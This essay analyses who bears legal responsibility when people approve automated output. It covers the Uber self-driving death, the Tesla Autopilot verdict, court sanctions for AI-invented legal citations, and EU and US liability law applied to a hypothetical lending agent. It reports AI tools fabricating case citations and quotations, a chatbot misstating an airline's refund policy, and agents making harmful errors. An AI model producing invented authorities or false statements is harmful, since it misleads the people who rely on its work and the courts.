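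A lone operator needed closer supervision, and Uber provided very little. Supervisors could review video from the driver-facing camera but rarely did. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video, although she had driven the route 73 times and earned a performance award. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

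Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed a warning to executives. According to Wired, he urged the company to put a second operator back in each car. Executives did so only after Herzberg's death. Miller also wrote that in February a car was "damaged nearly every other day", according to Fortune (2018). Uber's records show far fewer incidents, 37 in a year and a half, and in most of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Those records cover only cars in self-driving mode, which may explain part of the gap.

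Uber also got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own system, partly by changing the frequency of its radars. Engineers solved the interference within nine months of the death, so the burden of solving it beforehand, one factor in the Learned Hand formula for negligence, was probably not prohibitive for a company of Uber's size.

The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it seldom fails. On this account, improving the software makes the person less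 likely to catch its next failure. An engineer who has approved many harmless requests from an AI agent faces the same problem.

### Why prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it handed the case to another county's prosecutor, Sheila Polk. In March 2019 Polk (2019) replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no reasons beyond a thorough review of the evidence. She also doubted that the crash video accurately showed what a driver could have seen, and recommended that an expert analyze it.

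Polk cleared Uber, which removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County prosecutors with only the driver left to consider. Nobody has shown that their office's earlier work with Uber influenced what they did next. But Polk made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture, and without knowing her reasons, outsiders can't tell whether those findings would have affected it.

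Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. County Attorney Allister Adel explained, according to the Phoenix television station ABC15, that anyone who gets behind the wheel is responsible for operating the car safely. Police had concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road. Adel was applying the standard for an ordinary driver to someone hired to monitor a car driven by software.

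Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offense. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation, required her to pay for the victims' economic losses, and left open whether the offense would be a felony or a misdemeanor. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was a matter of time.

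The two sides also disagreed about which phone Vasquez had been looking at, but no jury had to decide because she pleaded guilty. Her lawyers said it was a work phone on her knee, showing a messaging program that Uber's employees used, while a television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. The camera had recorded her placing a phone low in the center console before the drive, and streaming records showed that the show played throughout the trip. Vasquez had earlier told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. If her lawyers were right, Uber's messaging contributed to the distraction and the company deserves more of the blame.

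Uber suspended Vasquez after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation that May. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. Fortune (2018) observed that by settling, the company had avoided a possible court precedent on liability for self-driving cars.

Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge", a term close to Elish's "moral crumple zone". It fits the charges against Vasquez better than the sentence. Five weeks after Vasquez's plea, a judge of the same court sentenced an ordinary driver who had hit and killed a motorcyclist while texting to four and a half years in prison, according to the Arizona Department of Public Safety's *Driver Convicted of Negligent Homicide*. That driver was convicted of negligent homicide, a conviction Vasquez avoided. Comparing two cases proves little, but Vasquez clearly didn't receive the heaviest punishment available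 for distracted driving.

### How the Benavides jury divided the fault

The Tesla case did reach a jury. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

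Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Their lead lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The NTSB had made a similar but milder point in its Uber report, listing Autopilot among several brand names that can confuse the public about how much a car does by itself.

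In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Under comparative fault, a jury estimates the whole loss and assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and each party owes that percentage of the loss. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives compensatory damages of $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These must be Tesla's shares after the division, since they and the punitive damages add up to the $243 million that Tesla owes. Dividing them by 0.33 gives the approximate whole loss.

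| Millions of dollars | Whole loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | 59.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 |
| Angulo | 70.0 | 46.9 | 23.1 |
| Compensatory total | 129.1 | 86.5 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages | | | 200.0 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.6 |

The jury assigned McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla, and it could divide the compensatory damages between them because those pay for the victims' losses. Tesla alone owed the $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct. That $200 million is more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed, so the size of the verdict doesn't reflect how the jury divided the fault.

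Comparative fault would also suit the case of the booking company's lost database. A jury could find that the engineer was somewhat careless in approving the deletion, but assign most of the loss to the people who gave the agent access to live data and neglected the backups.

### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). She refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

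The Chamber and other business groups object to holding a manufacturer liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a designer that follows common practice will be much harder to sue, even where that practice relies on people paying attention for longer than most can. But a company has little guidance when it designs a car if it has to guess which optional feature a future jury will consider essential.

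Other supporters of Tesla focus on the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify them. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would help Tesla only if the court applied it to the company's own share of the compensatory damages, which is $42.6 million. Punitive damages would then be capped at about $128 million, and the total would fall to roughly $170 million. Three times the full compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

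### Why the two cases ended differently

Much of the difference comes from the kind of proceeding. A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and it cannot assign her a percentage of the fault. Because prosecutors charged only Vasquez, Uber's failings could help reduce her sentence but could not lead to a judgment against Uber. A civil jury needs only to find a claim more likely true than not, and it can divide the fault.

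Another Tesla crash supports this explanation. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver in this case too, with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes it as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

Settlement also affected whether a jury judged each company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family before anyone had investigated its decisions in depth, so the family never put those decisions before a civil jury. Tesla turned down a chance to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what it now owes, according to Electrek (2026). Companies have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose badly, so published verdicts may understate how often a jury would blame the designer or deployer.

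The drivers also had different relationships with the companies. McGee was a customer who owned his car, so his victims had to show that Tesla itself was at fault. Vasquez was an employee, and American employers generally have to pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work. Uber had also built the system and set the conditions of the test. Herzberg's family could seek the whole loss from Uber without anyone having to work out Vasquez's share of the fault.

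No jury heard the evidence of what Uber knew, though one considering punitive damages would probably have wanted to. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, yet put them in cars whose software did not account for jaywalking. It also knew that some operators used their phones, and it had Miller's email. In Miami, the jurors did hear Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Tesla argued that this was unfair, but Bloom rejected the argument. Electrek's writers, who have long covered Tesla critically, thought she was plainly right because the company had used such claims to sell the feature.

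### The case for holding the drivers responsible

Vasquez had far better information than the booking company's engineer because she had a clear view of the road, and she could brake. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. Her training had included practice with motorized dummies that stepped into the car's path, and she told investigators that she routinely encountered jaywalkers on the job.

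She also looked away from the road repeatedly. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first loop that evening, she looked away for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Automation complacency explains why attention drifts after dozens of uneventful trips, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a television show, which according to the NTSB was already playing when she reached the public road.

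McGee had even less excuse in one respect, because no employer had given him an unusually dull task. He chose to search for a phone while his car was traveling at 62 mph. Neither Herzberg nor Benavides had agreed to take part in anyone's use of automation, and a driver who knows she is legally responsible has a reason to protect such people. If courts excused every driver who had come to trust the automation, they would weaken that reason when automation was already making it harder to stay attentive.

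These arguments justify holding the drivers responsible, but they don't reduce the companies' responsibility. A company that makes one person its last safeguard has to expect that person to fail sometimes and plan for it. The Benavides jury could consider both the driver's responsibility and Tesla's.

The argument from deterrence also has a practical limit, because Uber had already tried punishing operators for using their phones. The company fired nine of the 18 operators it caught with phones and retrained the others. One of the nine, Flavio Beltran, had designed the poster at the Tempe garage that warned operators not to use their phones. Another, Adam Caplinger, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers checked the video and found that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember doing. They told him they had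 to set an example and fired him.

Caplinger had broken a rule that protected other people's lives, and Uber had good reason to take him off the road. But his colleagues could conclude that he would have kept his job by saying nothing, since managers rarely looked at the video. Both men told Wired that they would never have taken their pictures with a second person in the car. That claim makes them look better, but the NTSB also thought that a second operator served as a reminder to pay attention.

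Vasquez talked freely to the police on the night of the crash. An officer read Vasquez her rights and told her a criminal case was possible but he didn't expect one. Prosecutors charged her two and a half years later. Other test drivers who followed her case had reason to say less after a crash, though nobody appears to have measured whether they did.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it relied less on drivers to admit their own lapses. It put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. Uber described the camera system as a coaching tool. It also gave every employee a way to report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

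## Lawyers who signed court filings with citations invented by AI

Vasquez had only a few seconds to stop the car. A lawyer who signs a brief usually has hours or days to look up every case it cites. Yet since 2023, lawyers in hundreds of American cases have filed papers citing court decisions or quotations that an AI tool made up. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations.

These cases are the clearest record of how courts treat people who approve AI output. Judges publish their reasons and often make each lawyer explain who used the tool and who checked the result. They also apply a duty that lawyers had long before AI. Most of the tools answered questions rather than acting as agents, and a person filed the result, so the cases are a good guide to sign-off on finished work but a poorer one to approving single actions or granting standing permission.

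### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers that lawyers file in federal civil cases. A lawyer who presents a paper certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law". In 1989 the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as "personal" and "nondelegable", so a lawyer who hands the research to somebody else still has to answer for it. A judge who finds a violation may sanction a lawyer, a law firm or a party, but the sanction can be no heavier than deterrence requires.

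Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, calls *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) the first high-profile federal court case involving citations invented by AI. The brief in *Mata* cited seven nonexistent cases and named a real judge as a panel member in one of them. The lawyers at first defended the cases as real, and the court fined them $5,000.

### Johnson v. Dunn: three lawyers punished, their firm released

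In May 2025 the law firm Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, a former head of Alabama's prison system, against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. William Cranford drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added the results without looking any of them up. Cranford, who did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, corrected the grammar and typos, then signed and filed both motions. William Lunsford, who led the group, let his name appear on both motions, although he had not read the first and had only skimmed the second. Johnson's lawyers looked up the citations and found five false ones.

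In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over citations invented by AI, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in each of their pending cases.

Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, because Rule 11 excludes motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Using that power requires bad faith or something close to it, so she assessed each person separately. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings and his firm's own policy. Cranford had not tried to verify what he was signing, though even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Lunsford had assumed that someone else was checking, and three hours after Manasco ordered a hearing, he asked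 to miss it.

Of the three, Cranford most resembles the approver of an AI agent's work. He told the court that he did not normally check citations added by his supervisors, and Lunsford said he would not have expected Cranford to. That might have helped Cranford under the substitution test, where the question is whether a comparable colleague would probably have done the same. Manasco did not accept the shared habit as an excuse for Cranford and treated it as a reason to punish Lunsford as well. The blame therefore reached a supervisor who had neither used the tool nor filed the motions, and whom a moral crumple zone would have protected.

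Manasco released Butler Snow. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission and full checks before they used it for research. After the incident, it paid another firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and the reviewers found no other invented citations. But Butler Snow conceded that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even when a senior colleague sends it. Under Rule 11, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but the rule doesn't cover discovery motions. Butler Snow might have fared worse if the motions had concerned anything else.

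### Lacey v. State Farm: two firms pay, their lawyers spared

Eleven weeks earlier, a decision in California had reached the opposite result. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. Trent Copeland of Ellis George, who was busy preparing for a trial, used two legal tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, along with Google's Gemini, to outline a brief. He sent the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and the lawyers there added its citations to the brief without asking where they came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before the brief was filed with Copeland's signature. About nine of the 27 citations in the brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

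The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to handle disputes over evidence. He found the brief persuasive and looked up the cases it cited. He could not find one of them, or a passage supposedly quoted from another, so he emailed the lawyers. About two hours later they filed a new version without the two errors he had noticed, and told him those references had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

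Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle" in his order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). He struck the briefs and refused to grant Lacey the evidence she was seeking, although she had done nothing wrong herself. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 went toward State Farm's legal costs. He did not penalize the individual lawyers, because their admissions were "full, fair, and sincere".

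| | *Johnson v. Dunn* | *Lacey v. State Farm* |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI | Reeves | Copeland |
| Signed | Cranford, with Lunsford's name also on the motions | Copeland |
| Did not check | Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford | Copeland and the lawyers at K&L Gates |
| Sanctioned | The three lawyers | Both firms |
| Spared | Butler Snow and two lawyers with no part in the motions | All the individual lawyers |

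The quality of the firms' AI policies does not explain the difference, since K&L Gates had blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without training and still had to pay. Manasco looked for individual bad faith, while Wilner judged the lawyers as a team. Wilner's approach gives firms a stronger reason to fix their routines, which matters because in both cases the false citations came from a trusted colleague and the firm's AI policy did not catch them. But if courts sanctioned only firms, a lawyer like Reeves, who broke a clear rule, would face consequences only if his employer imposed them. Rule 11 allows judges to sanction both the lawyer and the firm.

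### How much an admission is worth

By 2026, courts were paying close attention to how lawyers responded when caught. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided *Fletcher* that February. Heather Hersh was the only lawyer who had signed a brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges could not find the quotations in the free databases she named. She did not admit using AI until they asked her directly, and then said she had used it only to organize and tidy her text.

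The court fined Hersh $2,500. Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. She added that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risk, if that had ever been an excuse.

A month later, another federal appeals court penalized two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, far more heavily. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) describes how they refused to tell the court whether they had used AI or how they had checked their citations, called its order void, and accused the judges of harassment. The court fined each of them $15,000 and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations, because a lawyer has to verify them whatever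 their source. The lawyers' defiance explains only part of the penalty, since both also had disciplinary records for lack of candor and the misconduct ran through three appeals.

Lawyers who admit the error may still be punished. A Maryland lawyer who admitted using AI in her own discrimination case received a $1,000 fine and a referral to disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The three lawyers in *Johnson* confirmed the problem within four days of their opponent's accusation and apologized, but the court still removed them from the case. Manasco's survey of earlier decisions suggests that admitting fault reduced fines only slightly. Lawyers who promptly accepted responsibility mostly paid between $500 and $3,000, while those who had first defended invented cases as real paid between $1,500 and $5,000.

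Judges gave these reductions in penalty for honesty after the errors were discovered, not for self-reporting. In *Johnson*, *Lacey*, *Fletcher* and *Whiting*, a judge or an opponent found the errors first. The closest case to self-reporting in these orders is *United States v. Cohen*, a 2024 case that Wilner cites. A defense lawyer told the court that she could not verify citations in a colleague's brief, and the judge declined to find bad faith.

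A hypothetical lawyer discovers a false citation in a brief she has already filed. She would pay $1,000 if she confessed and $15,000 if she said nothing and was caught. On money alone, silence is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below one in fifteen. But confessing would also bring certain embarrassment and perhaps a disciplinary referral, and she might expect leniency anyway if she apologized after being caught. Courts would encourage self-reporting more effectively if they promised much more lenient treatment to lawyers who came forward first. Elrod says that a lawyer who finds such an error should alert the court immediately and ask to file a corrected brief, but does not say what the lawyer could expect in return.

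### What the rising number of cases shows about deterrence

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that judges now cite. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. By October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The earlier totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025) and from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

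| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Manasco and Bush both treated the continuing cases as proof that small fines had failed. Manasco reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, she would have had far fewer examples to list. But the number of cases can't support that conclusion by itself, because lawyers' use of AI almost certainly rose too. If AI-assisted filings tripled while those with invented citations doubled, the share with invented citations would have fallen by a third. The actual share is unknown because nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted filings.

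Most of the people in the database may not be lawyers. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who found that people representing themselves made up most of the American cases. In February 2026, Elrod counted only 239 American cases in the database that involved AI hallucinations in lawyers' filings. People who represent themselves have no law license to lose, and few of them are likely to read orders disciplining lawyers.

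Better detection could also explain part of the rise. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024 too. That objection is weak, since judges and opponents check the briefs in front of them and have little reason to reopen old ones. The steady pace of additions during 2026 is also hard to interpret. It might mean lawyers have become more careful, but courts often rule months after a filing, and the pace depends on how quickly Charlotin learns of decisions.

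The lawyers in *Johnson* are better evidence on deterrence than the total. They were experienced, their firm, Butler Snow, had warned them, and they had access to excellent legal databases. Reeves risked his reputation to save a few minutes, which suggests that he wasn't thinking about the penalty. A larger penalty does little to deter someone who isn't thinking about penalties. It may still work indirectly, by giving firms a reason to make checking routine. After the incident, Butler Snow announced a rule that somebody must confirm every citation before a filing goes out.

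### Why blaming the signer is fair here

A lawyer can quickly check a citation by typing it into a legal database, seeing whether the case exists and reading the relevant passage. If this takes five minutes, the five false citations in *Johnson* would have taken 25 minutes to check, and all 27 in *Lacey* a little over two hours. Two hours of work is a small burden compared with $31,100 and a lost motion, so under the Learned Hand formula, skipping the check was negligent unless the risk of error was very small. The risk wasn't very small, because lawyers already knew the tool could invent cases.

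A partial check would probably have revealed the problem. If nine of the 27 citations in *Lacey* were wrong, a lawyer who looked up five at random had about an 89% chance of finding at least one bad one, which would have been a clear reason to check the rest.

The signer could also have acted on what a check revealed. Reeves returned his changes to one of the motions early on a Sunday morning, and Cranford filed it on Monday afternoon, so Cranford had time to delete the doubtful citation or ask Reeves about it. He also had everything he needed to discover the error, whereas the booking company's engineer could refuse a deletion but her screen did not show that the database was live.

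Automation bias makes a fluent paragraph with a plausible case name seem trustworthy, but it is a poor excuse here because the signature requirement is meant to make lawyers check anyway. Cranford and the K&L Gates lawyers did not know they were relying on AI. They understandably trusted a colleague, but Rule 11 does not let a signer delegate that duty to a colleague.

The argument would fail if checking became much harder or impossible. Checking is already getting somewhat harder, because, as Elrod notes, AI now more often attributes false quotations or false statements of law to real cases. Confirming that a case exists takes a minute, but confirming that it supports a subtle point can mean reading the whole opinion. Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal research tools that look up real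 documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Lawyers can still open the original opinion, but if they had only another AI's summary to check against, their signatures would give little assurance that their filings were accurate.

The argument would also fail if an employer left too little time for checking, or punished people for doing it. A junior lawyer who had to sign fifty briefs a day would be much like the engineer with her forty requests, and most of the blame should fall on whoever set the quota. Cranford faced slight pressure of this kind, since questioning a supervisor's citations would have gone against his group's habits. But nothing in Manasco's order suggests that anyone had forbidden him to check or would have punished him for it.

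The argument for blaming people without lawyers is also weaker. They can search some free databases, but they may not know that AI invents cases or how to tell whether a real case supports their point.

### Why the tool makers are absent

None of the judges who issued these orders held the maker of an AI tool responsible, but they were not deciding whether the makers deserved blame. Rule 11 applies to lawyers, law firms and parties to the case, not to a company that merely sold the software. A client or lawyer who wanted compensation from the company would normally have to sue it separately.

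Such a lawsuit would also need evidence that is often missing from the sanctions orders. Copeland had used three tools and could not say which had invented the material, or whether he had made mistakes himself when copying his notes. Elrod accepts that hallucinations arise from the way developers train and build these systems. But a company could reply that lawyers knew about the risk and had a professional duty to check. That reply is stronger when the error is easier for the signer to catch.

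## Laws that divide responsibility between approver, deployer and designer

Unlike Rule 11, several laws can apply to the companies that make AI tools as well as those that use them. Their effects are easiest to compare in a single hypothetical case.

A bank buys a lending agent from a software vendor. The agent gathers an applicant's documents, estimates whether she can repay and proposes a decision. A clerk has to approve the decision before the agent sends the letter. A woman on maternity leave applies for a five-year loan of 20,000 euros or dollars at 8% interest. The agent treats her leave as unemployment and proposes a refusal. The clerk's screen shows "no current employment" and a low score, while a letter from her employer confirming her job is in another tab. The clerk, who spends an average of six minutes on each application, approves the refusal. She borrows elsewhere at 12% and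 pays about 2,360 more in interest.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of the vendor and the bank

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the designer, which the Act calls the provider, to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the same article, the design should also help them stay aware of automation bias. The lending agent meets part of this standard, because the clerk can reject a proposal. But its screen presents a wrong inference as a fact and leaves the contrary evidence in another tab, which makes the output hard to interpret correctly.

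Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the bank, which must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The bank must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article has no requirement for how much time those people get. A regulator could reasonably decide that a clerk with six minutes per application lacks the necessary support, but the bank could answer that it trained him and gave him the power to refuse.

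Both articles suit a clerk who approves one decision at a time. If the bank gave its agent standing permission to refuse small loans, it would mainly have to set limits beforehand and inspect the results later, as Baum and colleagues recommend for the professor's agent. They think Article 14 arguably allows this.

Under Article 73, the designer must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Violations of EU rules that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so a discriminatory refusal could qualify, but a simple misreading of someone's salary probably would not. A bank that identifies a serious incident must inform the vendor and the authorities. It may depend on the clerk to identify one, since he is most likely to open the employer's letter and see the mistake. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people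 who report violations, but those protections do not excuse the clerk's earlier approval.

The bank does not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk credit systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on lenders before December 2, 2027.

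The amendment also softened a training duty for deployers of every kind of AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

Once the high-risk rules apply, regulators will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. These fines don't apply to the clerk because he is not a deployer. The applicant receives none of the money and must seek compensation under other laws.

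### Who compensates the applicant in Europe

Her best claim, which has little to do with AI, rests on a 2004 EU directive. It forbids businesses that supply services from treating women less favorably because of maternity, and it requires countries to provide real and effective compensation. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to prove that there was none. She would not normally have to show that the clerk was careless.

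The new Product Liability Directive targets designers, but it would not help her much. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products and expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Under a correction published in May 2026, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8.

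The directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and for the financial losses that result. It does not cover extra interest on a loan unless one of these harms caused it. The booking company could not claim for its deleted database either, because only natural persons can claim and the data was used for business.

The applicant would have a stronger claim against the vendor if the agent had done a different kind of damage, such as erasing her family photographs while collecting her documents on her phone through the bank's app. She would first present enough facts to make her case plausible. The court could then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refused, or if the software had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, the court would presume that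 the software was defective. If the technology were so complex that she faced excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the damage, she would only have to show that the defect or link was likely. The vendor could try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The directive gives more protection to people harmed by someone else's approval than to people harmed by their own. If the clerk had carelessly approved the deletion of the photographs, the vendor would still be liable to the applicant for the whole loss, although it might recover some of the money from the bank under national law. The jury in the Benavides case, by contrast, reduced Tesla's share of the compensation because of the driver's fault. If the applicant had approved the deletion herself, a court applying the directive could reduce her claim or reject it.

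A bank can also become a manufacturer under the directive by building its own agent or putting its name on one. Substantially modifying an agent it bought may have the same effect.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, came closer to the applicant's problem. It covered fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

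Even that law might not have helped the applicant, because the bank had a clerk approve each refusal. The proposal's introductory text said there was no need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person made the decision, because the victim could trace the damage to that person.

### Employers, lenders and the defense of autonomy in North America

The American rule of *respondeat superior*, which exposed Uber to a claim over Vasquez's driving, would also make the bank pay for a wrong by its clerk, even if it had hired and trained him carefully. The clerk would remain personally liable, but victims usually pursue the employer because it is more likely to have the money. The rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, and a clerk who did all that anyone could do in six minutes may not have. American negligence law also seldom compensates strangers for purely financial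 losses.

The applicant would do better under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law that forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including sex and requires them to give specific reasons for a refusal. If a court found the treatment of her maternity leave discriminatory, the bank could owe her the $2,360 and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Even without damages, she would know from the stated reason, "no current employment", exactly what to dispute.

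*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a deployer can be liable even if no employee approved the harmful output. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt reasonable care but had not taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate, and he lost money by relying on its answer.

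Air Canada pointed out that its website had the correct information, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal didn't need to establish who had built the chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information rather than a bad judgment about credit. Still, a bank whose agent wrongly told customers they were ineligible for a loan could face a similar argument.

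California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, puts part of this reasoning into law. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. They are not automatically liable, and they can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, dispute whether anyone could have foreseen it, or point to the fault of other people. In the loan case, the vendor could not tell a California court that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that the clerk should have opened the employer's letter, so the law does nothing about the moral crumple zone.

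### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He said companies had often announced that an agent escaped their control when the records showed it had done what people told it to do. He compared AI to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

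In the loan case, it isn't clear who wielded the hammer in Ferguson's comparison. The vendor designed an agent that misclassified maternity leave as unemployment, the bank chose the agent and set the clerk's workload, and the clerk gave the final approval. A prosecutor or manager could use the comparison against the clerk as easily as against either company.

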